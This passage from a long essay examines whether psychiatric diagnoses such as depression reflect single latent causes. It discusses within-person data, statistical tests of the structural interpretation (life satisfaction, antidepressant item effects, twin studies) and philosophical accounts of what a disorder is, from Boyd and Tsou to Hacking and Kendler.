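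The two levels sometimes agreed. In three other samples, the average correlation between positive and negative emotions within people differed from the correlation across people by at most 0.08. Across all six samples, Fisher and colleagues found that the averages agreed in four of nine comparisons.

Fisher and colleagues put more weight on the finding that correlations varied two to four times as much among individuals as among groups. But their "groups" were the same people on different occasions, so the group correlation unsurprisingly barely changed. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how wrong a group result is likely to be about an individual. The variation among individuals is more informative. After Fisher and colleagues removed the carry-over from one rating to the next, the individual correlations between low mood and worry had a standard deviation of 0.21. With about 130 ratings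 per person, chance alone would produce roughly 0.08, so people seem to differ in how closely their worry follows their mood.

Fisher and colleagues claimed that group findings apply to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, reject the "only if", and they seem to be right. If a drug lowers everyone's anxiety by two points, the average effect in a trial will be two points and will hold for each patient, even though some patients are always more anxious than others and the process is therefore not ergodic. Researchers need people to be alike only in the respect they are generalizing about, which is a much weaker requirement than ergodicity.

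Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, made the same comparison for intelligence. They had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 complete nine tasks of memory and mental speed on about 100 days over roughly six months. Across people, the tasks showed the usual pattern, with three narrower abilities that all loaded on *g*. Within people, the structure varied from person to person, and *g* was much less prominent, especially after the researchers removed practice effects. Perceptual speed loaded 0.27 on *g* across people, but −0.06 in the average structure within people. On days when their memory was unusually good, people were on average no quicker than usual at comparing strings of digits.

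Schmiedek and colleagues also tried to predict each person's score on one task from her scores on the other eight that day. After practice effects were removed, weights based on differences between people predicted almost all the tasks no better than the person's own average did. Some of this may be noise, because scores vary less from day to day within a person than they do between people. But noise alone would not easily explain why episodic memory's loading on the general factor rose from 0.54 to 0.82 while perceptual speed's loading disappeared.

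Clinical studies have found similar differences. *When Average Isn't Good Enough* (2024) examined psychological skills such as "defusion", noticing a thought without getting caught up in it. On average, people had slightly fewer symptoms in weeks when they used this skill more (coefficient −0.12). But the coefficient ranged from −0.44 at the 10th percentile of participants to +0.24 at the 90th, so the skill may have been useless or even harmful for some. *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions* (2023) found that people lost interest in things when they used fewer phone apps than usual, but people who habitually used few apps showed no such loss compared with others.

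Latent variable models can also fit changes within people. In *The Protective Effect of Decentering* (2026), a model with separate factors for symptoms, well-being and impairment fitted people's month-to-month changes acceptably, although more than 70 per cent of the variance in each measure came from stable differences between people. This is better evidence about processes within people than a one-time survey would be. But a single model fitted to everyone's changes still describes an average, and a model fitted to each person separately might differ.

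### Weinberger's objection

In 2015 the philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within individuals. He relied on Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which a causal claim describes what would happen under an intervention. If smoking causes cancer in a population, making people smoke must raise the risk for at least some of them. If differences in *g* cause differences in test scores, changing someone's *g* must change that person's scores. If he is right, only locally homogeneous constructs can be causes, and the purely between-person causation that Borsboom and colleagues had defended does not exist.

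Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replies that *g*, unlike smoking, describes a person's position relative to others. If John has a *g* score of 1, that means only that he is above 84 per cent of the population. One could therefore lower his score to 0 either by making him less intelligent or by changing the population until its average reaches his level. Borsboom compares this to the cyclist Vincenzo Nibali's win in the 2014 Tour de France. Nibali could have ridden exactly as he did and still finished second, without the yellow jersey, if someone else had ridden faster.

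The reply shows that a causal claim can be purely about differences between people, but the claim is limited. If John answered 40 items correctly, he would still answer 40 correctly in the new population, and only his rank would change. It also matters how the population changes. If a training programme raises everyone else's intelligence and their scores rise as a result, then intelligence is a cause within those people, as Weinberger said. To avoid this, one would have to replace them with more intelligent people, which is closer to comparing than to intervening.

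Borsboom concedes that he does not find the purely between-person interpretation plausible, and says that research on "the effect of antidepressants on depression" hardly makes sense under it. Weinberger therefore seems to be right about what psychologists usually mean, even if the model doesn't require this interpretation. But it is hard to find out whether they are right. Van Bork and colleagues note that giving someone a lot of alcohol to lower his intelligence might affect his answers directly, and that a drug that lowers depression scores raises the same problem.

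### Telling a patient that depression caused her insomnia

A psychiatrist who tells a patient that depression caused her insomnia could mean that people who are more depressed generally sleep worse, so a less depressed person in her place would probably have slept better. Data from many patients can support that claim, but it compares her with someone else. The patient will probably think the psychiatrist means that she would be sleeping well if she had not become depressed. A factor analysis of a thousand other people's questionnaires can't establish this, however well the model fits. If "depression" is only shorthand for whatever is keeping her awake, the explanation is true, but she learns nothing useful from it.

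The psychiatrist can look for evidence about this patient, such as whether her mood fell before her sleep got worse, whether the same thing happened in earlier episodes, and whether she sleeps better when her mood improves. A diary could answer some of these questions, though a divorce or a new medication might have disturbed both. Randomized trials also provide evidence about individuals without tracking anyone's daily changes, because the difference between the treated and untreated groups estimates the average effect of treatment on the people in the trial. If treatment for depression improves sleep on average, it may well improve hers, but it could do so by acting on sleep directly. The psychiatrist could tell her with more confidence that insomnia is common in people with depression and, if it is true, that hers began after her mood fell.

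## Tests that can reject a common cause

A drug can lower total scores on a depression scale by reducing depression or only by improving sleep, and researchers can sometimes tell which by looking at each symptom separately. A common cause should change all its indicators together in predictable proportions, so a treatment that changes them in other proportions is evidence against a common cause. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) turned this idea into a theorem and a statistical test in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*.

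These tests examine the structural interpretation, according to which the indicators are related to everything else only through the latent variable. Treatments, genes and life events can then affect the symptoms only by changing the latent variable, and the symptoms have no effects of their own. Lack of sleep could not make a depressed driver crash, for example, although her depression could. This is much stronger than the claim that one factor explains the correlations between items. Yet once a one-factor model fits, psychologists commonly assume the structural interpretation by using the total score in other research and ignoring the separate items.

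### The same difference for every item

Suppose that Z is any variable outside the questionnaire, such as whether a patient received a drug or a placebo. In the one-factor model, Xᵢ = λᵢη + eᵢ. If the structural interpretation is true, then among people with the same η, knowing Z reveals nothing more about their answers. The average score on item i in group z is therefore:

E(Xᵢ | Z = z) = λᵢ × E(η | Z = z) + E(eᵢ)

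The error term has the same average in both groups, so it disappears when we subtract one group's average from the other's:

E(Xᵢ | drug) − E(Xᵢ | placebo) = λᵢ × D

D is the difference between the groups' average η. Nobody can observe D, but it is the same for every item, so dividing the groups' difference on each item by that item's loading must give the same number.

Suppose low mood has a loading of 0.8 and insomnia a loading of 0.4. If a drug improves mood by 0.4 standard deviations and sleep by 0.2, both results imply that D is 0.5, and the structural interpretation passes. If the drug improves both by 0.4, the mood result implies that D is 0.5 but the sleep result implies that it is 1.0, so the interpretation fails. The trial must be large enough to rule out chance. Even if the loadings are known exactly, a discrepancy of this size would arise by chance about one time in seven with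 100 patients in each group. With 400 in each group, researchers would usually detect a real discrepancy of this size.

This test can distinguish between models that fit equally well. In the earlier example of four abilities that strengthen each other, the one-factor model fitted but would fail this test. Its loadings were equal, but training one ability raised that ability about three times as much as the others.

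Z can be a treatment, a later event such as death, or a variable that neither affects the latent variable nor is affected by it. Researchers don't need to control for confounding, because under the structural interpretation even a confounded association must follow the pattern of the loadings.

A failure could instead mean that the loadings are wrong. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) describes two ways to estimate the ratio of two items' loadings, either from the treatment's effects on those items or from the items' correlations with a third item. Only the second method assumes that the items' errors are uncorrelated, so if the two estimates differ markedly, that assumption may be false.

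VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore devised another test, which needs at least three groups but no estimated loadings. Suppose one drug improves mood by 0.4 and sleep by 0.2 compared with a placebo, while a second drug improves mood by 0.2 and sleep by 0.4. Whatever the loadings, the drugs can't both act through a single variable, because the ratio of the effect on mood to the effect on sleep would then be the same for both drugs.

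### Life satisfaction and death

The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people to rate five statements from 1 to 7, and researchers add up the ratings. One factor accounts for much of the variation in people's answers. In a study of 12,998 participants in the American Health and Retirement Study, Kim and colleagues found that the most satisfied third had 0.74 times the risk of dying over the next four years that the least satisfied third had. They controlled for many other variables, including age, wealth, illness and personality. They also analysed each statement separately:

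| Statement | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| My life is close to my ideal | 0.75 | 0.61–0.91 |
| My conditions of life are excellent | 0.79 | 0.66–0.95 |
| I am satisfied with my life | 0.72 | 0.62–0.84 |
| I have got the important things I want | 0.85 | 0.73–0.99 |
| I would change almost nothing if I lived again | 0.98 | 0.83–1.16 |

A statement with a lower loading should have a weaker association with death. If the last statement had three-quarters of the loading of "I am satisfied with my life", for example, its risk ratio should be about 0.78. The observed ratio was close to 1, and its confidence interval excluded 0.78.

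VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their first test to 12,135 of the participants, with death as Z. If the structural interpretation were true, the test statistic would average 4, and a value as high as the observed 57.25 would occur in only about one in 90 billion studies. For the second test, they divided 10,362 participants into four groups by whether they had died and whether they had exercised at least once a week. The statistic was 141.73, compared with an expected average of 8 under the structural interpretation. Some of that discrepancy may come from exercise rather than death, but a discrepancy from either would count against the structural interpretation.

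The test doesn't identify what went wrong. For example, older people might be more inclined to say they would change nothing, whatever their satisfaction, and they are also more likely to die. The first test would detect this effect because it doesn't control for age. Kim and colleagues controlled for age and still found no association for the last statement, so age is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

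VanderWeele and Vansteelandt conclude that a single latent variable, "life satisfaction", does not account for the scale's relation to other things. The scale may still be a useful summary of how people regard their lives, and whether a lack of regret is part of life satisfaction is a question about the concept. Without the last statement, the remaining four might pass the test with mortality as the outcome, but they could fail with another outcome or with a treatment. Passing with many different treatments and outcomes would be evidence for the structural interpretation, though not proof.

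A rejection also doesn't rule out a common cause. One cause might largely determine people's answers to all five statements while something else affects their answers to the last. The test rejects only the stronger claim that everything goes through a single variable.

### What an antidepressant changes

Lisinski, Hieronymus and colleagues (2019), in *Item-based analysis of the effects of duloxetine in depression*, combined data on 3,575 patients from 13 trials that compared the antidepressant duloxetine with a placebo. They calculated the drug's effect on each of the Hamilton scale's 17 items to find out whether the total score understates its benefits. Some of the results are below, in standard deviations. A positive number means patients on the drug did better.

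| Hamilton item | Week 1 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Psychic anxiety | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Guilt | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| General bodily symptoms | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Waking in the night | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| Gastrointestinal symptoms | −0.30 | 0.09 |
| Weight loss | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| Total score | 0.05 | 0.37 |

After one week, the drug had improved mood but made gastrointestinal symptoms and weight loss worse. The total score barely changed because these effects nearly cancelled out. If all these items have positive loadings, a change in one latent variable cannot move them in opposite directions. After eight weeks, waking in the night had hardly improved. If depressed mood had a loading of 0.8, this item would need a loading of about 0.05 to fit the pattern, and a clinician could learn almost nothing about depression from an item with such a low loading.

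Lisinski and colleagues did not compare these effects with loadings, so they did not formally test the structural interpretation. But all 17 items seem unlikely to pass that test.

When a test rejects a common cause, a realist can reasonably blame the items rather than conclude that the latent variable isn't real. Østergaard (2023), in *Is the total score of the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale affected by*, points out that the scale covers stomach, sexual and sleep problems and bodily anxiety, which are also common side effects of antidepressants. If a drug makes a patient nauseous, her clinician may record the nausea as a symptom of depression. Hieronymus, Lisinski and colleagues (2021), in *Do side effects of antidepressants impact efficacy estimates based on the Hamilton*, used data from 4,647 patients to examine whether side effects and Hamilton ratings vary together.

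The items that are less likely to pick up side effects could still share a cause. Effects of 0.44 on mood, 0.28 on guilt and 0.19 on general bodily symptoms fit a single latent variable if their loadings are about 0.8, 0.5 and 0.35. Researchers could check whether the loadings have these values in the same patients, but they would have to decide beforehand which items to exclude. Otherwise they could explain away any failure by excluding whichever item caused it.

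Comparing several treatments would avoid some of these problems. Lisinski and colleagues also compared duloxetine with four SSRIs, a class of antidepressants that act on serotonin, using data from another 28 trials. After adjusting for overall improvement, they found no significant difference between duloxetine and the SSRIs on any item. We would expect this result if both kinds of drug acted on depression itself. But duloxetine also acts on serotonin, so the drugs might affect several symptoms separately in the same way. Comparing a drug with psychotherapy would be more informative, because the two are less likely to have the same direct effects on symptoms.

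If a treatment acts on symptoms directly, it can change the correlations that researchers use to find the latent variable. Suppose a new pill improves only sleep and fatigue. As more people take it, sleep and fatigue will vary together for a reason unrelated to depression, and a one-factor model that used to fit may stop fitting.

### Bereavement, breakups and stress

Another test compares depressive episodes that have different causes. If bereavement and job stress both produce symptoms only by making people depressed, the resulting symptoms should differ only as they would between higher and lower levels of depression. Keller, Neale and Kendler (2007), in *Association of Different Adverse Life Events With Distinct Patterns of Depressive Symptoms*, found differences beyond these among 4,856 twins in Virginia who had recently had depressive symptoms. In up to four interviews over a period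 of up to 12 years, the twins rated 12 symptoms and said what they thought had caused them. Deaths and breakups were associated with sadness, loss of pleasure and loss of appetite, while chronic stress was associated with fatigue and sleeping too much.

People prone to fatigue might also be more likely to end up in stressful jobs. To rule this out, Keller and colleagues compared episodes within each of 1,719 people who had attributed their episodes to different kinds of event. The symptoms again varied with the event. The researchers found similar differences when they looked only at episodes that met the full criteria for major depression.

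Different symptom patterns after different life events are not enough to refute a single latent variable. If bereavement makes people more depressed than stress does, it should increase the symptoms with high loadings the most, which would also change the pattern. A single latent variable is harder to reconcile with guilt, which people often reported after breakups but rarely after deaths. Both events were associated with more loss of pleasure and less fatigue, relative to the other symptoms, so both would have to fall at the same end of the latent variable's range. Guilt should then have been high after both or low after both.

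The evidence has weaknesses. When different interviewers questioned 119 people again about a month later, agreement on the cause was only moderate (a kappa of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). People may also report the symptoms they think suit the event, such as sadness after a death. Even if the pattern is real, the symptoms may still have a common cause. Ending a relationship can make someone depressed and also give her a direct reason to feel guilty. That direct effect would violate the structural interpretation, but depression could still cause the other symptoms.

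### Genetic influences in twins

Twin studies apply the same test to genes. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If one twin's low mood predicts the other twin's insomnia better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, genes probably contribute to the correlation between the two symptoms.

Geneticists compare two models of how this happens. In a common pathway model, all the genetic influences that the symptoms share go through the latent variable. Each symptom may also have some genetic influences of its own. Suppose that genes account for 40 per cent of the variance of η. Two symptoms with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 correlate at 0.56, and genes account for 0.224 of this. With loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 the correlation is 0.48, and genes account for 0.192. The genetic share is 40 per cent for both pairs,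 and must be the same for every other pair:

genetic part of the correlation = λᵢλⱼ × 0.4

In an independent pathway model, genes and environment each affect the symptoms directly, with separate loadings aᵢ and cᵢ:

correlation = aᵢaⱼ + cᵢcⱼ

Genes might then explain most of the correlation between insomnia and fatigue but little of the correlation between low mood and guilt. The common pathway model is the special case in which the ratio of aᵢ to cᵢ is the same for every symptom. If it fits much worse than the independent pathway model, genes and environment do not act only through one latent variable.

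Kenneth Kendler and colleagues studied the nine criteria for major depression in this way in 2013. Their sample was 7,500 adult twins, including 3,084 pairs, according to McGuffin's *Different genetic factors influence specific symptom dimensions of DSM-IV major depression*. The best-fitting model had three genetic factors. According to NEJM Journal Watch, one was associated with psychomotor and cognitive symptoms, another with sad mood, loss of pleasure and worthlessness, and the third with bodily symptoms, especially poor sleep and fatigue.

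If genes affected the symptoms only through a single latent variable, depression, they would all change the symptoms in the same proportions, and even many different genes would not create three factors. Finding three factors suggests that genes affect the symptoms by more than one route. Of the evidence here, this result seems the most direct challenge to a single common cause of the DSM criteria, because it concerns the criteria themselves and does not depend on drugs with side effects or on people's own explanations.

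But people also lose sleep for reasons unrelated to depression, and these can be genetic. *A population-based twin study of the symptomatic diagnostic criteria for major depression* (Kendler and Aggen, 2023) used interviews with more than 9,000 twins to compare symptoms that occurred during an episode of major depression with those that occurred outside one. On average, the correlation between identical twins for the same symptom was 0.35 during episodes and 0.20 outside them. One explanation is that insomnia during an episode is partly an effect of depression, which runs in families, whereas insomnia at other times has more varied causes. A twin study that mixes the two could find extra genetic factors that have little to do with depression. Another explanation is that people may remember and report their symptoms more accurately when several occur together.

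Researchers with genetic data can apply the theorem to individual variants. Two variants that affect symptoms only through depression must affect low mood and insomnia in the same ratio, even if one variant has much larger effects. Since single variants usually have tiny effects on psychiatric symptoms, the test requires very large samples.

### Several latent variables, or one that is nearly right

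Defenders of latent variables can accept these results and propose more than one variable. *The structure of the symptoms of major depression* reports that factor analyses of community samples supported a single dimension, but that more recent analyses suggest several. A meta-analysis of four common depression questionnaires found one factor for general severity and another for bodily symptoms. Latent variables like these could be correlated, which would explain why a single factor often fits fairly well.

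This reply is testable as long as there are fewer latent variables than items. With two latent variables, a treatment's effect on each item is λᵢ₁D₁ + λᵢ₂D₂. Three items give three effects but only two unknowns, D₁ and D₂, so the model can still fail. With three latent variables, it would fit almost any three effects. The reply also raises a problem for realists about depression. If mood, bodily symptoms and concentration depend on separate variables, "depression" may be only a name for their combination, even if each of the three is real.

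Another reply is that the structural interpretation is approximately true. Large samples can reveal very small departures from a model. If the life satisfaction study had been a tenth as large, the same departure would have given an average test statistic of about 9.3, just below the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt themselves accept that a structural model could be a reasonable approximation for some scales.

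Whether an approximation is good enough depends on how it is used. A total score might work well for tracking changes in a population's health. But it would mislead a doctor who wanted to know whether helping people overcome regret would prolong their lives, because the one item about regret had practically no association with death. For questions like this, the size of the discrepancy on each item matters more than whether the test rejects the model.

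### Scores as summaries that researchers construct

VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, proposes giving up the assumption that a scale measures a single hidden quantity. In his view, something real produces people's answers, but it almost always has many dimensions, and the score is a summary that researchers construct. He accepts the reflective model's assumption that answers depend on an underlying reality, but not its use of a single number to represent that reality. He rejects the formative model because it treats the researchers' summary as the reality itself. His position is realist about what produces the answers and close to instrumentalist about the score.

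One of VanderWeele's examples is an index of social integration, which combines religious attendance, membership of community groups, number of close friends and marital status. Among 76,362 participants in the Nurses' Health Study, those in the top quarter of the index developed coronary heart disease at 0.79 times the rate of those in the bottom quarter. When the researchers analysed each component separately, those who attended religious services more than once a week had 0.82 times the rate, but there was no evidence that the other components were associated with heart disease. VanderWeele notes that confounding may still explain some of this. But someone who had seen only the total might have recommended joining a community group, which the results for the separate components don't support.

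He suggests that researchers define the construct first, derive the items from that definition, and analyse the items separately as well as together. He argues that researchers now often rely on factor analysis to determine what a construct means, so unsuitable items get into scales. For example, one hope scale includes a statement about having been successful in life, though a successful person can be hopeless.

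The score can still have a causal interpretation, but it is complicated. Suppose a scale counts insomnia, fatigue and guilt, and we want to know how a score of 2 affects sick leave. VanderWeele imagines a trial that gives each person a combination of symptoms drawn at random from those of real people who score 2. Suppose 60 per cent of those people have insomnia and fatigue, with a 30 per cent chance of taking sick leave, and 40 per cent have fatigue and guilt, with a 10 per cent chance. The average chance is then 22 per cent. In a clinic where 20 per cent have the first combination and 80 per cent the second, the same score gives 14 per cent. The effect of the score therefore depends on how common each combination is among the people who have that score. VanderWeele acknowledges that nobody could run such a trial without knowing all the underlying states, and that the interpretation also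 assumes researchers have controlled for confounding.

His practical advice seems sound even for realists, since analysing items separately is how they would find out whether a structural model holds. His claim that the underlying reality is almost always multidimensional goes further than his evidence, which is mainly a few scales and the observation that things like marriages and religious services vary in many ways. A gas also varies in many ways, since its molecules move at different speeds, but its temperature alone determines whether heat will flow from it into a cold bottle.

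## What kind of thing a psychiatric disorder could be

Depression might be real even if no single latent variable produces all nine of its symptoms. Measles is real because one virus causes it, but blackbirds are also real, and no single hidden cause gives them their beaks, songs and nests. Philosophers and psychiatrists have proposed several kinds of thing that a disorder could be, and each proposal calls for different evidence. The usual test cases are major depression and schizophrenia, whose symptoms include hallucinations and delusions. Hysteria is a good third case because doctors diagnosed it for centuries and then abandoned the diagnosis. Patients had fits, paralysis or numbness, but doctors could find no nerve damage. DSM-III, the 1980 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, divided these complaints among several new diagnoses.

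### A disease with one cause

A disease entity has a defined cause, characteristic symptoms and a characteristic course. Psychiatry's best example is general paresis, which filled many asylum beds in the nineteenth century. Patients typically became grandiose, then demented and finally paralysed. Researchers traced the condition to syphilis, and in 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the syphilis bacterium in the brains of patients who had died of paresis. Paresis occurred only in people with syphilis, although most people with untreated syphilis never developed it. Doctors could also test a patient's blood for syphilis independently of her mental symptoms, a check that latent variables usually lack.

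The psychiatrist Awais Aftab recounts in *You Aren't In The DSM* (2025) how followers of the German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin hoped to find similar diseases behind other diagnoses. So far, researchers have not found one behind schizophrenia. Studies of patients' relatives suggest a broad spectrum of conditions, while patients' prognoses suggest a narrower illness. Eugen Bleuler, who coined the name in 1908, already wrote of "the group of schizophrenias". Finding a disease entity within a diagnosis tends to break up the diagnosis rather than confirm it. Some patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, for example, may have an undiagnosed autoimmune disease. If doctors learn to identify that disease, they will separate it from schizophrenia, just as their predecessors separated paresis from insanity.

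Major depression is an even less likely candidate, given the evidence that different life events and several genetic factors produce different symptoms. Some people diagnosed with hysteria probably had epilepsy or multiple sclerosis that their doctors missed, and nobody found a single cause for the rest.

### Property clusters and biological kinds

The philosopher Richard Boyd developed a less demanding account, mainly with biological species in mind. Blackbirds share many features, but no single one is essential, so an albino blackbird is still a blackbird. Causal mechanisms such as interbreeding and common ancestry keep the features together. Boyd called such a group a homeostatic property cluster. In 2011 Kenneth Kendler, the psychologist Peter Zachar and the philosopher Carl Craver applied the idea to psychiatric disorders, where the mechanisms can include genes, habits, social pressures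 and symptoms that cause one another. A common cause, a symptom network or both could therefore hold a cluster together.

This flexibility makes the account easy to satisfy unless it requires the mechanisms to be roughly the same from patient to patient. Suppose a loop between poor sleep and low mood keeps one patient's symptoms going, while inflammation keeps another's going. "Depression" would then cover two clusters that look alike. Whether patients share a mechanism is also a question for schizophrenia. We can't answer it just by showing that certain symptoms often occur together, because they could do so either way.

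Tsou (2021), in *Philosophy of Psychiatry*, adopts Boyd's account but requires at least some of the mechanisms to be biological and inside the person. He defines mental disorders as biological kinds with harmful effects. On this view, kinds can be more or less natural. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are near the natural end of the scale, while hysteria is near the artificial end because mainly social mechanisms sustain it. Tsou thinks biology determines the general form of a disorder, such as psychosis, and society influences how it appears. For example, one man might attribute the voices he hears to demons and another to the secret police.

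Tsou thinks a condition can be a disorder even if nothing in the body has gone wrong. The social-work scholar Jerome Wakefield holds that a disorder involves a harmful failure of some mental mechanism to do what it evolved to do. Tsou finds this too restrictive, because some depression is a normal reaction to loss or stress and can still do enough harm to need treatment. He criticizes the DSM for not separating such reactions from chronic depression that results from a dysfunction. He also thinks anxiety is a core sign of depression, although the DSM criteria leave it out. So he regards depression as a biological kind but does not accept the DSM's definition of it.

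His biological requirement is hard to apply. Every human action involves biological mechanisms, including a hysterical paralysis, so their presence does not distinguish schizophrenia from hysteria. A better test is whether the symptoms would still occur together in a society with different expectations. Psychosis occurs in very different societies, which is some evidence that schizophrenia, or at least something close to it, passes this test. Hysteria does worse on it. In the 1880s, patients of the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris had attacks that followed regular stages, and such attacks became much rarer after he died. On Boyd's account, these patients may have belonged to a real cluster that the hospital itself maintained. On Tsou's account, the cluster was largely artificial, though the patients' suffering was real.

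### Practical kinds

Zachar had earlier proposed that psychiatric categories are practical kinds, meaning stable patterns that people can identify with varying degrees of reliability and validity. The patterns exist, but there may be several good ways to group them, and the best one depends on the purpose. "Shrub" is a practical kind. It groups roses with rhododendrons, which is useful to a gardener deciding what to plant along a wall but not to a botanist studying ancestry.

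Schizophrenia qualifies as a practical kind fairly easily, since the diagnosis helps predict how patients will fare many years later. Depression qualifies too, but the rule for diagnosing it is difficult to justify on practical grounds. A practical kind can have an arbitrary boundary, but someone should be able to explain what the boundary is for. Robert Spitzer, who led the development of DSM-III, said the manual required five symptoms because four seemed too few and six too many. In *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026), Aftab compares this threshold with the one for high blood pressure, which doctors choose to manage the risk of heart disease. The DSM thresholds don't seem to optimize anything so clearly.

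It also matters whose purposes a category serves. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, an American physician, invented "drapetomania" as a diagnosis for enslaved people who ran away. Escape was a recognizable pattern of behaviour, and slaveholders had a use for calling it an illness. Hysteria likewise gave doctors a name for complaints they couldn't explain, whether or not the name helped the patients. An account of practical kinds therefore needs a view on which purposes are legitimate, which studying the patterns alone won't provide.

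### People who respond to being classified

The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people, unlike insects, can change when they learn how others have classified them. That change may then lead experts to revise the classification, a process he called a looping effect. For example, Aftab describes a community that had built an identity around Asperger's syndrome, which DSM-5 absorbed into autism. Many members felt that the revision was taking that identity away. Veldmeijer and van Os (2026), in *Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?*, write that diagnosis can act as an "identity intervention", drawing on Veldmeijer's experience as a patient and van Os's work as a psychiatrist.

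A change in the number of diagnoses isn't enough to show looping. The DSM-IV task force expected its new criteria to increase autism diagnoses only modestly, but the recorded rate rose from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 150 over a decade. Clinicians may have begun diagnosing people who had not changed much. Looping requires the people themselves to change, as Charcot's patients may have done when they learned what doctors expected an attack to look like.

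Depression is probably open to some looping, because a person's view of herself is part of the condition. The diagnosis might deepen one patient's sense of worthlessness and relieve another's guilt. A schizophrenia diagnosis may change how a patient lives and how others treat her, but people who don't know of the diagnosis also hear voices. Tsou thinks biological mechanisms keep such disorders fairly stable despite looping. Even where looping is strong, the condition could be real, but findings from one decade might not hold in the next.

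### Diagnoses that psychiatrists have discarded

The history of psychiatry suggests a more general reason for doubt. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed 12 theories that scientists had once accepted but whose central entities turned out not to exist. One of these entities was phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to release. According to the argument philosophers call the pessimistic induction, if past scientists were so often wrong about what exists, present scientists probably are too.

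In *Toward a limited realism for psychiatric nosology* (2014), Kendler makes the same argument about diagnoses. He lists 12 that psychiatrists have abandoned, including hysteria, drapetomania, neurasthenia (nervous exhaustion) and monomania (insanity about a single subject). Doctors who used them thought they were describing real conditions. Unless today's psychiatrists have a special reason to think their diagnoses are right, those will probably be abandoned too. Kendler concludes that nobody can credibly claim that current categories correspond to reality as the elements in the periodic table do.

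Kendler doesn't give up on realism altogether. He thinks psychiatric illness in general is real, because people will still be vulnerable to severe disturbances of mind and brain in a thousand years. But he is not confident about the categories used to divide it up. The German psychiatrist Alfred Hoche compared his colleagues' changes to these categories in 1912 to pouring the same liquid from one set of bottles into another. For particular diagnoses, Kendler recommends the coherence theory of truth, on which a claim is true if it fits well with the other things we confidently know. He pictures a diagnosis as a piece in a sparse jigsaw, with strings connecting it to facts about genes, the course of illness and treatment. Schizophrenia has a strong link to genetics, for example, while depression has only a weak link to fish oil. On this view, a diagnosis becomes more real as it acquires more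 and stronger links.

Kendler's historical argument is weaker than it first appears because he lists only diagnoses that failed and doesn't count those that lasted. Twelve failures out of 15 diagnoses would strongly support his argument, but 12 out of 200 would not. General paresis is one diagnosis that lasted, and descriptions of melancholia have been recognizable for a thousand years.

Doctors also gave up the diagnoses on Kendler's list for different reasons. DSM-III divided hysteria, but neurologists still see patients with one of its symptoms, unexplained paralysis. Lypemania was an early nineteenth-century name for something close to melancholia. Drapetomania was wrong because running away from slavery is not an illness. None of these cases is quite like phlogiston, a substance that never existed. An entity realist can also accept that a theory is badly wrong about something that exists.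 Kendler's history therefore gives us good reason to expect that today's definitions and boundaries won't last, but much less reason to think that nothing in patients corresponds to them.

Realists in other sciences often reply to the pessimistic induction with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the practical success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not largely true. Kendler mentions this argument for balance, but it does little to support psychiatric diagnoses, because most treatments work for many of them. If the same drug helps people with depression and people with panic disorder, its success is not evidence that the boundary between the two disorders is in the right place.

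The coherence theory also has the odd consequence that a diagnosis can become more real without any change in the illness. Researchers have learned a great deal about the genetics of schizophrenia since 1950, and on Kendler's account this made the diagnosis more real. A diagnosis can also have strong connections without being a single condition. Eighteenth-century doctors diagnosed swelling of the body as "dropsy". It often had a poor prognosis, and foxglove helped some patients. We now know that heart, kidney and liver disease can all cause it.

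A realist can keep nearly everything useful in Kendler's proposal by treating coherence as evidence that a diagnosis corresponds to something real. Each connection between a diagnosis and other findings is a claim about the world, such as the claim that relatives of people with schizophrenia have a higher risk of it. It would still make sense to follow Kendler's rule for revising the manual, which is to change a diagnosis only if the change connects it more closely to other findings.

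### Whether a diagnosis can explain its own symptoms

In 2024 two Finnish researchers, the psychiatrist Jani Kajanoja and the neuropsychologist Jussi Valtonen, began a dispute with the American clinicians Ronald Pies and Mark Ruffalo over whether depression can explain the symptoms that define it. In *Will Denial Make DSM's Validity Problem Go Away?*, Valtonen and Kajanoja argue that a DSM diagnosis only describes a patient's symptoms, so citing it as the cause of those symptoms is circular. They also argue that nobody has found an underlying condition that matches the criteria. They point out that no laboratory test is specific to any DSM syndrome, that patients often qualify for several diagnoses, and that treatments are rarely specific to one.

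They compare the manual to a committee that decides to treat loneliness as a medical problem, writes criteria for "major loneliness syndrome" and gives it a code. Doing this doesn't create a new entity that makes people lonely, and saying that the syndrome causes loneliness would distract from the social causes.

Pies and Ruffalo replied in *Our Closing Argument in Defense of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, published in *Psychiatric Times*. Their main premise is that diagnostic criteria are signs of a condition, not the condition itself. They also hold that doctors can reasonably say a condition causes symptoms before anyone knows how. Neurologists diagnose migraine from what patients report, without a laboratory test, and nobody accuses them of circular reasoning. Pies and Ruffalo describe the underlying condition as a hypothesis that researchers can test against family history, the course of illness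 and the response to treatment. By "cause" they mean that if Smith did not have schizophrenia "or a related condition", he would not be hearing voices.

Pies and Ruffalo avoid the circularity by giving "depression" what MacCorquodale and Meehl called surplus meaning, so that the word refers to more than the symptoms. But they still need evidence that the condition exists, and the statement about Smith doesn't provide any. If a "related condition" can be anything else that makes people hear voices, the statement would be true however many different conditions psychiatrists had grouped under "schizophrenia".

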